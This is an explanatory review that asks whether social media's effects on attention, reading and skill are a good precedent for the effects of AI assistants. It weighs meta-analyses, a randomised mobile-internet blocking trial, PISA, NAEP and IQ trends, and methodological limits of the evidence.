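# Social Media as a Precedent for AI Harms: Evidence on Attention, Skill and Human Agency

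## What does it mean to call social media a precedent for AI?

Social media are online services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where people post material and scroll through a feed that software assembles for them. AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on request. In public debate, people often cite the history of social media as a warning about AI assistants. They argue, roughly, that smartphones and social media spread across the world before anyone had good evidence about their effects on the mind, that these technologies wore down attention and thinking, and that governments and schools responded years too late. They say AI assistants are now spreading in the same way, and that this time skill and judgement are at stake.

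Belli (2026), who co-founded the group that became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, draws on that experience in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. The essay describes a technology that people adopt in large numbers while its makers ask for trust and policymakers don't intervene, and then identifies it as social media. In a March 2026 lecture, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt said that people around the world are becoming "less intelligent, less happy, less competent" and that AI will speed this up, according to MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the "decline of humanity"* (2026). An opinion piece in Fortune (2025), by a writer who was at college when Facebook arrived, complained that society was "repeating the same mistake, only faster".

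The argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement with US states and to change its platforms. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, report that child-safety advocates see the main lesson as the need to act sooner on AI.

Ambrose (2026) instead sees social media as a precedent for bad regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off a legislative reflex to protect children. Ambrose warns against moral panic and objects that many of the nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states copy measures, such as age verification and blanket bans, that were already ineffective for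 social media.

### The three claims inside the argument

The argument sounds like a single thought, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The damage claim: digital media damaged people's attention, thinking or skill.
2. The likeness claim: AI assistants act on people in a similar way.
3. The timing claim: society reacted too late to social media and should react earlier to AI.

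Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If the damage claim is true but the likeness claim is false, then phones did harm people's attention, but this tells us very little about AI assistants. AI could still do harm in a different way. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), which covers more than 500 studies, suggests such a difference. Research on older technologies mostly describes disrupted attention, while early work on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) points to a possible erosion of higher-order thinking, which the review treats as a hypothesis.

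Some versions of the timing claim depend on the damage claim more than others. "We saw the harm and acted late" requires the harm to be real. A weaker version, that nobody set up the measurements that could have settled the matter while it was still easy to change course, holds even if the harm turns out to be small. Haidt and Zach Rausch add, in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, that social media is now so enmeshed in children's lives that removing it is very hard, even where parents and many teenagers wish it gone. That is a reason to start studying a technology early if it spreads fast and is hard to withdraw, but a weaker reason to restrict it early. If the damage from social media was slight, early restrictions would have burdened people for little benefit, which is the outcome that worries Ambrose.

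Some evidence suggests that the people who build AI have paid little attention to its effects on cognition, mental health and skill. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health and none with the loss of skills. The search did not cover journals in education, medicine or psychology, where most of the relevant studies appear, so it measures the priorities of AI engineers and is a poor guide to how much is known about these harms.

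### How many people use each technology

The most recent worldwide figures come from Digital 2027, a report by the agency We Are Social and the media-analytics company Meltwater, as cited in MarketingNews' *La inteligencia artificial ya llega al 39% de la población mundial* (2026). It counts 5.81 billion social media "user identities", equal to 69.9% of the world's population, and 3.24 billion monthly users of generative AI, or 38.9%. Over the preceding year, the number of social media identities grew by 2.7% and the number of generative AI users by 57.2%.

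A user identity is closer to an account than to a person, and We Are Social warns that identities may not correspond to unique human beings. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, the previous edition, nevertheless argued that its total tracks real individuals reliably. The same series put the AI figure at 2.42 billion in April 2026, and the October count is about a third higher. ChatGPT's growth makes such a rise plausible. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and over 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

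ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time at six years, probably because it counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, rather than from 2004, when it opened at Harvard.

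User counts also don't measure how heavily people use a product, since a monthly user of an AI assistant may have asked it only one question. MarketingNews reports that the average internet user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and online video, and that the average active TikTok user spends nearly two hours a day on the app.

### What the harm would be a harm to

Much of the public debate over social media concerns mental health, bullying and predators. The argument about attention and skill is separate, and it involves four outcomes that people often treat as one.

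Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task for minutes at a time. Psychologists usually measure it by counting errors on a long, dull computer task, such as pressing a key for every digit except 3. Inhibitory control is the closely related ability to hold back an automatic response or ignore a distraction. Both come up often in research on short-form video, which means clips of seconds to a few minutes shown in an endless feed, as on TikTok, Reels and Shorts.

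Reasoning and literacy are broader, covering what a person can work out and what they can understand from a text. Large national and international tests track both over decades. Someone could have excellent sustained attention and still read badly, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

Skill means being able to do a particular thing well, such as reading an X-ray or writing a program. Deskilling, or skill atrophy, is the loss of a skill someone already had because a tool now does the work. For example, a driver who once knew the city by heart follows a satnav for ten years and then gets lost without it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place because a tool replaced the practice, as when a child gets a calculator before learning the times tables and never learns them. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that deskilling is a matter of degree,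 with an unpractised skill fading slowly and partially.

A researcher can detect deskilling by testing the same driver before and after they start using the tool. The child has no earlier skill to measure, so a researcher can detect never-skilling only by comparing that child with others who learned without the tool. Never-skilling is also harder for the person affected to notice, because they never had the ability and so don't miss it.

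Agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and judgements and act on them. It is the hardest of the four to measure. A person may keep all their skills and still spend an evening on a feed they meant to close, or adopt an AI assistant's opinion without evaluating it.

### Why handing work to a tool is not yet a harm

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI assistant, to reduce mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard definition: doing something physical that changes how much information a task requires a person to process, which makes the task less mentally demanding. Its examples are programming a phone to remind you of an appointment and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture. The second example shows that offloading is ordinary behaviour that doesn't require technology.

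*Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) notes that studies have consistently found that people perform better when they can offload information than when they rely on memory alone. But people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start, according to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*.

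That result is easy to overinterpret. Someone who leaves their shopping list at home hasn't memorized the items, but their memory is no weaker than it was, and they could still learn next week's list by heart. To show harm, a study has to find that the ability itself has declined. The way to test this is to measure how well people do the task without the tool when they know in advance that they won't have it.

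Even a real decline in a skill may not matter much; hardly anyone misses being able to extract square roots by hand. A decline does matter if the tool can fail at a bad moment, if the person needs the skill to check the tool's work, or if harder skills build on the lost one. The calculator is the usual reassuring example. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that it does little or no harm to adults, provided they already know arithmetic.

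According to Technology Networks' account of Risko and Gilbert's review, people offload when they believe the aid will do better than they would. That belief can be wrong, so people can also misjudge when to offload.

### How to read the studies

Most of the evidence begins with a correlation. Suppose teenagers who watch more short-form video make more errors on an attention test. The video may have harmed their attention, or teenagers who were already distractible may choose more video because books bore them. A third factor, such as poverty or lack of sleep, may also cause both the viewing and the errors. Žnidarič and colleagues cite reviews in which children's existing attention difficulties may predict later screen use, and they find that social and economic circumstances often shape both technology use and test scores.

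A randomised trial gets round this by assigning people to groups by chance, so that any later difference between the groups can only come from the treatment or from luck. For example, a researcher tosses a coin for each of 400 students, has the "heads" group give up their phones for a month, and then tests everyone. But no one can run such a trial over a whole childhood, and a month-long trial will not detect an effect that takes ten years to build.

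When researchers can't run a trial, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in people who took something up with the change in people who did not. Suppose reading scores fall from 500 to 490 in schools that allow AI assistants, and from 505 to 502 in schools that ban them. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second, −10 − (−3), or −7 points. The schools can start with different scores, but the method assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the assistants. It also needs a group that has not taken up the technology, and that group is shrinking now that 3.24 billion people use generative AI every month.

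Then there is the size of an effect. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. On an IQ test the average is 100 and the SD is 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups in SD units:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD

If one group averages 100, another averages 97 and the standard deviation is 15, d is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table translates these values, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

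| Cohen's d | Gap on an IQ-type scale | Where the average member of the lower group would rank in the higher group | Chance that a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 points | 46th percentile | 53% |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 42nd percentile | 56% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 points | 31st percentile | 64% |
| 0.8 | 12 points | 21st percentile | 71% |

Many studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

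An effect size (d) of 0.2 would be too small to notice in any one person, but it can still matter across a population. If everyone's score dropped by 0.2 SD, the share of people more than two SDs below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half.

Small effects are also hard to detect. A simple two-group trial needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. The typical study in the review by Žnidarič and colleagues has around 100, enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.55 or larger. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it. The review also searched specifically for negative effects, so it cannot be used to weigh benefits against harms.

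Its separate set of 22 recent papers on AI offers even thinner evidence. The papers rely heavily on self-reports, and most cite none of the older empirical research on digital media. All are single-time studies, and only two include a part that lasted weeks. A one-afternoon study can find that people think less hard while an assistant is helping them, but deskilling takes months or years, and detecting it requires testing the same people again later without the tool.

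## Has social media weakened people's attention?

People who claim that attention spans have shrunk usually cite a figure of 47 seconds. It comes from Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how long people stay on one screen before switching to another. Her first studies, in 2003, found an average of two and a half minutes. The average had fallen to 75 seconds by 2012 and was 47 seconds between 2014 and 2016, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Smartphones and Social Media May Be Shrinking Our Attention Spans* (2026). Based on these figures, the report states that the average person's attention span "is now under 60 seconds".

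Mark's figures measure how long people stay on one screen, not how long they can concentrate. Someone writing a report might look up a date in a browser, answer a colleague's message and return to the report within two minutes. That person has switched screens three times but may have concentrated throughout. Someone who looks at a spreadsheet for ten minutes while thinking about something else would appear to have a longer attention span if it were judged by time per screen.

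Time per screen can fall because people receive more messages, use more programs at work, have got used to checking things, or have become less able to concentrate. Only the last is a loss of capacity. Detecting it would have required giving the same attention test, in a quiet room, to comparable people in 2003 and 2016.

The figures have limits even as a record of behaviour. Mark's team timed office workers with stopwatches in the early studies and with logging software in later ones, and the software catches quick glances at another window that an observer may miss. The last measurements were made before TikTok's worldwide launch in 2018, so they are not evidence about short-form video, and what the news report describes as "now" was about ten years ago. Mark is more cautious about the cause than many who repeat the number, saying only that smartphones and the constant supply of information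 may be contributing.

### Short-form video and attention

Research on short-form video deals with attention more directly. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. It found that people who used more short-form video tended to have poorer cognition (r = −0.34), with the strongest links for attention and inhibitory control. The correlation for attention corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.8, a large effect.

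But the total of 71 studies is misleading here, because only 14 of them measured cognition. Most of the others dealt with mental health.

| Outcome | Correlation with short-form video use | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition overall | −0.34 | 14 studies |
| Attention | −0.38 | One of the two most studied abilities |
| Inhibitory control | −0.41 | One of the two most studied abilities |
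| Language, memory and working memory | Weak | Few studies |
| Reasoning | No association | 1 study |

The finding of "no association" with reasoning is very weak evidence because it rests on a single study, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site. *Swiping More, Thinking Less* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) concludes from two studies of young adults that using TikTok hinders analytic thinking.

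A bigger problem is how the researchers measured use. According to Silicon Canals, about half of the 71 studies relied on addiction scales, which are questionnaires about loss of control, preoccupation and use that interferes with daily life. Most of the 14 cognition studies also had people rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing them. So a typical study might ask students whether they keep scrolling when they want to stop and whether they find it hard to resist temptation. The answers will correlate even if short-form video does no harm, because the two questions are nearly the same.

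Laboratory tests avoid this overlap because they don't depend on people's opinions of their own attention, and at least one study that used them found a smaller gap. In *An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students*, students who overused short videos did worse than others on a Go/No-go task (respond to one kind of signal, hold back for another), with d = 0.42, and on a Stroop task (name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour), with d = 0.38. These differences are about half the size the pooled correlation implies, but they are still real.

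### How well the criticism holds up

The meta-analysis caused some alarm. According to Brown (2025), Haidt described what was happening as "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". Brown's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, attacks this kind of reaction. Brown points out that the cognition result rests on 14 studies and mostly concerns compulsive use.

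Brown is right about the 14 studies, since Nguyen and colleagues give the same number. Brown also writes that all 14 come from China. This is plausible because 74% of the full set come from Asia, but that figure doesn't prove it. If it is true, the result may not apply to other countries.

Brown's main argument is that if short videos damaged the mind, people who watched for longer should do worse, yet the correlation between viewing time and cognition was only −0.20, which Brown calls very weak. The correlation with cognition was −0.37 for addiction scores and −0.55 for "intensity", which measures emotional attachment to the apps. Brown suggests instead that poor self-control leads people to scroll compulsively.

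This argument is weaker than it looks. An r of −0.20 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, which is between small and medium, so longer viewing does go with poorer cognition. People are also bad at estimating how long they spend on an app, and random measurement errors weaken correlations, so the true link with viewing time could be stronger than the studies suggest. However, *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, a survey of medical students, found that attention control had no significant link with viewing time but a moderate one with how often students used the apps. Frequent checking may matter more than hours, or it may just be a better sign of who is easily distracted.

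Brown's point about the direction of cause is better supported. Nguyen and colleagues classify 87% of their studies as correlational, and such studies can't establish cause on their own. idw's *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026) reports that researchers at Graz University of Technology found that people with ADHD have particular difficulty breaking away from short-form video. Nguyen and colleagues also describe research by Lin and colleagues in which heavier users did worse on sustained attention in a one-time comparison, but a long-term experiment found no significant change in attention after people used short-form video. One null result can't settle whether short-form video weakens attention, though long-term experiments are the kind of study that could.

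Brown's headline is stronger than this evidence supports, because the correlations can't show whether short-form video harms attention or is harmless.

### How certain the evidence is for young people

Concern about attention centres on young people, and the evidence on them is no better. *Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of short-form video in people aged 25 and under. Heavy use was consistently associated with more inattention, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.30. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 studies and very low in the other 30, the bottom two of the four levels on the widely used GRADE scale.

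These ratings reflect the type of study more than any single flaw. GRADE starts observational research at "low", and Ebster and colleagues lowered a study's rating by one level if, for example, its sample was small or it used general screen time as a stand-in for short-form video. Of the 42 studies, 88% questioned or tested people only once, and 31 took place in China. The studies used 15 questionnaires for problematic use and set the threshold for "excessive" viewing anywhere from two to seven hours a day, and none took viewing time from phone logs.

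A frequently cited Austrian experiment provides only weak evidence that heavy viewing harms attention. Students who watched more than four hours a day had a weaker P300, a brain signal that appears about 300 milliseconds after something rare or unexpected and that researchers associate with attention. But the experiment compared only 14 heavy users with 15 others, and it relied on the students' own reports of how much they watched. The two groups may also have differed in sleep, in ADHD symptoms or in many other ways.

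Ebster and colleagues take their agreement with Nguyen and colleagues as a sign that the pattern is solid. *Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning in adolescents* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026) likewise reviewed 23 studies and found attention and self-control the most affected. But reviews on the same topic draw on the same pool of studies. The Austrian experiment appears in both Nguyen's and Ebster's papers, as do several Chinese school surveys. If those surveys count teenagers who were already distractible as harmed by social media, every review that includes those surveys will repeat the mistake.

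### What happened when people blocked mobile internet

To get past this problem, researchers have to change how people use their phones and measure the effect on their attention. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomised trial, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to block all mobile internet for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a laptop or tablet.

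The trial had a crossover design. It randomly assigned participants either to block mobile internet for the first two weeks or to carry on as usual and block it for the second two. Each group therefore served as a comparison for the other, and everyone took the same tests at the start, after two weeks and after four.

The attention test was a five-minute online task. Participants saw a stream of pictures and had to press the space bar for every city (90% of the pictures) but not press it for any mountain. After minutes of pressing, it is easy to press for a mountain too, so the task draws on inhibitory control as well as sustained attention. The score, called d-prime (unrelated to Cohen's d), rises as people make fewer errors of either kind.

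| Group | Measure | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1–2 | Daily phone screen time | 314 min | 161 min | 265 min |
| Blocked in weeks 1–2 | Attention score | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked in weeks 3–4 | Daily phone screen time | 336 min | 322 min | 190 min |
| Blocked in weeks 3–4 | Attention score | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

In the first two weeks, the group with the block gained 0.16 points while the waiting group lost 0.04, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.20 points. When the waiting group then got the block, it gained 0.19 points. If practice at the test had caused the improvement, the waiting group should have improved in the first two weeks too.

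The effect size, pooled over both groups, was 0.23, which is small by the usual standards. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, so this isn't quite the same as a Cohen's d between two groups. They also describe the effect as roughly equal to the sustained attention people lose over ten years of ageing, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. Sustained attention declines slowly with age, which is the main reason the ageing comparison sounds dramatic. In the first two weeks, 59% of people with the block improved, against 46% of those without it, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 16.

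Most participants didn't keep to the block. Of the 467 who had agreed to it, 266 set up the app and only 119, or 25.5%, kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Castelo and colleagues kept people who didn't comply in the main analysis, which was the right choice because people who can go two weeks without mobile internet probably differ from people who can't. But this means the result reflects an attempt to block mobile internet more than two weeks without it. The effect among those who complied was 0.26, barely larger than the effect across all participants. If mobile internet did serious damage to attention, one might expect a bigger gap, although those who didn't comply had often cut down too.

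Many people also dropped out, so the attention result is based on 244 people, about half of those who started. Those who finished the trial had started with better attention and mental health than those who dropped out, and 83% of the sample were clearly motivated to use their phones less.

The study wasn't blinded either. Participants knew whether their phone's internet was blocked, and they knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being. The waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks in which they had blocked nothing, although their test scores didn't improve. The test is therefore better evidence than the self-reports, but it could also be biased, because someone who has just given up mobile internet for two weeks may try harder on a boring task.

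When the first group got mobile internet back, its average score fell from 2.91 to 2.85, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Castelo and colleagues report that mental health and well-being were still significantly better than at the start, but they don't claim this for the attention score. The group was also still using its phones 49 minutes a day less than before the trial, so any lasting gain might depend on continued lower use.

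The trial can't show how much of the effect comes from social media, because the block also cut phones off from email, news, games and everything else online, while leaving Instagram available on a laptop. Castelo and colleagues tested whether more sleep, more time offline, more social contact or better self-control explained the gain in attention, and found that none did. They suggest that with fewer distractions on their phones, people get more practice at focusing on one thing.

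### What distracts people in the moment

Shorter experiments test whether people think worse during or just after using a phone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, randomly assigned 72 students to spend 30 minutes swiping through TikTok-style videos, watching a nature documentary or sitting quietly. The students then saw single digits and judged whether each was odd or even, or whether it was above or below 5. A triangle indicated which judgment to make, and on some trials the students had an extra half-second between the triangle and the digit.

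Most people use the extra time to prepare. When they had to switch from one judgement to the other, the documentary and no-video groups did better with the extra time, but the short-video group didn't. Without it, the three groups performed about equally. Luo and colleagues conclude that short videos leave people able to react but less ready to prepare.

However, the evidence for this is shaky. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall speed or accuracy when switching. The published analysis also appears to treat the data as if the same 24 people had gone through all three conditions, but each condition had a different group of 24. That makes the reported significance of the key result unreliable.

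In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something you planned, such as posting a letter on the way home. They interrupted 60 people during a task and gave each person TikTok, Twitter, YouTube or nothing to use. Only the TikTok group then became significantly worse at carrying out their intentions. This comparison helps separate the effect of short videos from that of social media in general. But each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment probably overestimates the effect. Neither experiment shows how long the impairment lasts.

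A more famous claim, the "brain drain" hypothesis, is that a phone can impair people's thinking even when they don't touch it, because ignoring it takes effort and leaves less for the task at hand. Early experiments found lower working memory and poorer sustained attention in people who had a phone nearby. Later studies gave mixed results, and one even found some positive effects of the phone's presence, according to *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* (Christodoulou and Roussos, 2025).

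Christodoulou and Roussos found no significant effect of a phone's presence on attention in an experiment with 144 young adults in Greece, but they designed it to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5). If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment of this size has only about a one in five chance of finding it. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found a small but significant effect, which would explain why some experiments detect it and others don't. The evidence that notifications distract people is stronger. People who hear one do worse on demanding tasks, even if they don't respond to it.

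One claim in research on media multitasking, such as texting while watching a lecture, is that people do worse while they are doing two things at once. Žnidarič and colleagues estimate that this effect is small to moderate, and larger when the tasks are complex or unrelated.

The other claim is that people who multitask a lot are more distractible even when they have only one thing to do. The same review calls this association reliable, but it has replicated poorly. In 2017 the psychologists Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein repeated the original tests twice and mostly did not find it. They then pooled the published studies and found a weak association, which was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. As with short-form video, any association may also arise because distractible people multitask more.

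### Distraction, habit or lasting loss

People who say that phones have damaged attention may mean that phones distract us in the moment, that they have given us a habit of distraction we could still break, or that they have permanently reduced our ability to concentrate. The evidence supports the first claim and makes the second plausible, but it doesn't establish the third.

Momentary distraction ends soon after its cause does. Notifications and multitasking clearly have this effect, and a silent phone on the desk may have a small one. It can still be costly. A student whose phone interrupts every lesson will learn less, even if their attention is as good as ever once the phone is gone. (Whether school phone bans raise test scores is a separate question.)

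If social media use creates a reversible habit, people would do worse on attention tests even without a phone in sight, because they have got used to frequent rewards and changes, and they would recover after some time away. The trial by Castelo and colleagues is consistent with this, since attention improved within two weeks. It is also consistent with momentary distraction, because participants took the five-minute test online, outside a laboratory, and some may have scored better only because their phones bothered them less during it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the trial and testing everyone in a laboratory, with their phones in another room.

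A loss of attention would be lasting if people still did worse after months away from their feeds, but nobody in these studies stayed away that long. The two studies that Ebster and colleagues class as longitudinal surveys tracked body image and short-video addiction, not attention. Ebster and colleagues also cite research on screen time in general, which suggests that children with ADHD symptoms are drawn to screens and that heavy use then makes the symptoms worse. But those children kept using screens, so the research can't show whether the effect is permanent or would fade if they stopped.

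The adults in Castelo's trial were also in their mid-teens, on average, when the first iPhone came out. Their improvement shows, at most, that people can recover attention they once had. A child who has used social media feeds since age eight may never have developed it, which would be equivalent to never-skilling. To find out, researchers would need to follow children who got smartphones at different ages, record their use from phone logs, and test their attention every year with their phones out of reach.

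## Have reasoning and reading skills declined, and are phones to blame?

Reading scores among 15-year-olds in rich countries have fallen since about 2012, and their maths scores since about 2018. In many countries adults also read less well than adults did a decade earlier. Phones are a plausible cause, because the timing roughly fits and reading takes concentration, but IQ scores in some countries began to fall in the 1990s, and studies that take phones out of classrooms find small gains or none.

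### Fifteen-year-olds around the world

The widest comparison comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run since 2000. OECD (2026) reports that 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 tests, and that average reading and maths scores in member countries were the lowest yet.

| Subject | Average in an earlier year | Average in 2025 | Change 2015–2025 | Change 2022–2025 |
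|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 501 (2012) | 466 | −28 | −14 |
| Maths | 502 (2009) | 469 | −22 | −9 |
| Science | 506 (2009) | 486 | −7 | 0 |

The averages in the table come from the Reuters report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026), and the changes come from the OECD. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives a lower reading average for 2025, 461, probably because that average includes countries that joined the tests later.

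Reading scores fell by about 0.28 standard deviations (SD) over the ten years, so the average student of 2025 would have ranked at about the 39th percentile in 2015. This conversion treats one SD as about 100 points, which is how PISA's designers set the scale and is still accurate. In science, for example, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 258 points apart. On a bell curve that gap is 2.56 SDs, so one SD is about 101 points.

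The OECD also equates about 20 points with a year of schooling, which makes the reading loss nearly a year and a half. It warns against relying on this conversion, because students gain about 25 points a year in the United Kingdom but only about 10 in Serbia.

Changes in reading scores varied widely between countries. Over the decade to 2025, scores fell by 64 points in Iceland, 62 in the Netherlands, 60 in Norway and 55 in Finland, but by only 7 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and by 3 in Singapore. They rose by 14 points in Taiwan and 34 in Türkiye, where science scores rose by 62.

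Whether scores have declined also depends on the starting year. According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, Scotland's reading average fell from 526 in 2000 to 488 in 2025, but the 2025 score isn't significantly different from the one in 2006, a year before the first iPhone.

### American children since the 1970s

The United States has a longer record, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Its main tests assess students by grade level and change with the curriculum, but a separate long-term series has given 9- and 13-year-olds largely the same kinds of questions since the 1970s.

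| Group and latest test | Reading since 2019 or 2020 | Reading since the first test | Maths since 2019 or 2020 | Maths over the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, 2024 | −5 | Same as 1992 | −3 | Higher than in the 1990s |
| Grade 8, 2024 | −5 | About the same as the early 1990s | −8 | Higher than in the 1990s |
| Age 9, 2025 | No significant change | Higher than 1971 | Lower | Higher than 1978 |
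| Age 13, 2025 | −4 | Same as 1971 | Almost −10 | Higher than 1978 |

The changes for grades 4 and 8 since 2019 come from K-12 Dive. A 5-point fall in reading is about 0.13 SD, less than half the ten-year fall in PISA. The figures for 9- and 13-year-olds come from *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), by NCES, the government's education statistics centre, and *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026), by the National Assessment Governing Board.

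Haidt described this record in his March 2026 lecture as "50 years of progress, up in smoke, gone", according to Notebookcheck's *Smartphones and social media causing decline in cognition and attention span*. That is true of 13-year-olds' reading, but not of their maths or of 9-year-olds' scores in either subject. The 9-year-olds gained 4 points in each subject between 2022 and 2025.

NCES's *Lower average reading score in 2024 reflected in score declines* also shows opposite changes within the average: the weakest quarter of fourth-graders read worse than their counterparts in 1992, while the strongest quarter read better. If phones caused the decline, either they harmed weak readers much more than strong ones or something else protected the strong readers.

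Reading scores have fallen most among twelfth graders. Their average in 2024 was 10 points lower than in 1992, according to NCES's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Reading Assessment at Grade 12*. But about six of those points had been lost by 2005, when hardly any teenagers had smartphones and Facebook was a site for students.

### Adults

The second round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Average literacy had risen over about ten years only in Finland and Denmark, and had stayed flat or fallen in the rest. Numeracy did better, rising in several countries. American adults' scores fell in both skills, and the gap between the best and worst performers widened (Education Week, 2025).

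Adults in Finland and Denmark read better than they did before, even though they carry smartphones. Over a decade, however, reading scores among 15-year-olds fell by 55 points in Finland and 39 in Denmark. Phones alone don't easily explain both trends. They might harm only people who are still learning to read well, which would be never-skilling, but the difference could equally come from something that happened in Finnish and Danish schools.

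### IQ scores fell before smartphones

For most of the 20th century, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. A person who scored 100 by the standards of 1980 would have scored about 109 by the standards of 1950.

Scores then began to fall in several countries, most clearly in Scandinavia and Finland, where the armed forces test nearly all young men. In Norway, scores rose among men born up to around 1975 and fell among those born later. These men took the test at 18 or 19, so the decline began in the mid-1990s. Finnish scores peaked in about 1997 and Danish scores in about 1998.

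In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used Norwegian records to compare brothers born years apart. The younger brothers scored lower, by about as much as the national trend predicted. If immigration, or larger families among less able parents, had caused the decline, the brothers should have scored about the same. Something in the environment must have changed, such as schooling, reading habits or leisure.

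Smartphones and social media didn't cause the earlier decline in IQ scores, though they could have contributed to later declines. But anyone who attributes all of a recent decline to phones has to explain why the earlier cause stopped having an effect. A good test would be whether IQ scores fell faster after smartphones arrived. The Norwegian study can't be used to test this, because its youngest men were born in 1991 and took the test in about 2010.

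American evidence reaches further but is less reliable. In 2023 Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues analysed the scores of nearly 400,000 adults who had taken a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning and finding patterns, but rose in mentally rotating objects. People chose to take this test, so the mix of people taking it may have changed over the years. The rise in one ability makes a general loss of intelligence unlikely.

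### The case against phones

Timing is the strongest part of the case against phones. Pew Research Center surveys found that 37% of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2012, 73% had access to one in 2015 and 95% did in 2018. PISA reading scores peaked in 2012, and American 13-year-olds' scores were also at a high point that year. According to the foreword to the OECD report on PISA 2025, reading fell between 2018 and 2025 in three quarters of the education systems with comparable data. A cause that acted only through American schools couldn't explain a decline in so many countries at once.

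The kinds of mistakes students make are also consistent with phones being to blame. Performance on PISA's reading tasks fell most where the texts were long, while the ability to find a single piece of information declined least between 2018 and 2022. The OECD also counts "hasty readers", who answer simple questions quickly and wrongly. In its *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, their share rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025 by one calculation, and to 9% according to the summary. This looks like what one would expect from people used to swiping through short videos, but students who are impatient or don't care about the test would produce the same pattern.

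Evidence from East Asia also provides some support. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 28% of students in OECD countries see classmates distracted by devices in most or all science lessons, compared with fewer than 10% in Japan and Korea. Japanese students also spend the least time on devices for fun at school, 24 minutes a day. Both countries remain near the top of the international rankings. However, they differ from Europe in many other ways, and Korea's reading score still fell by 14 points in a decade.

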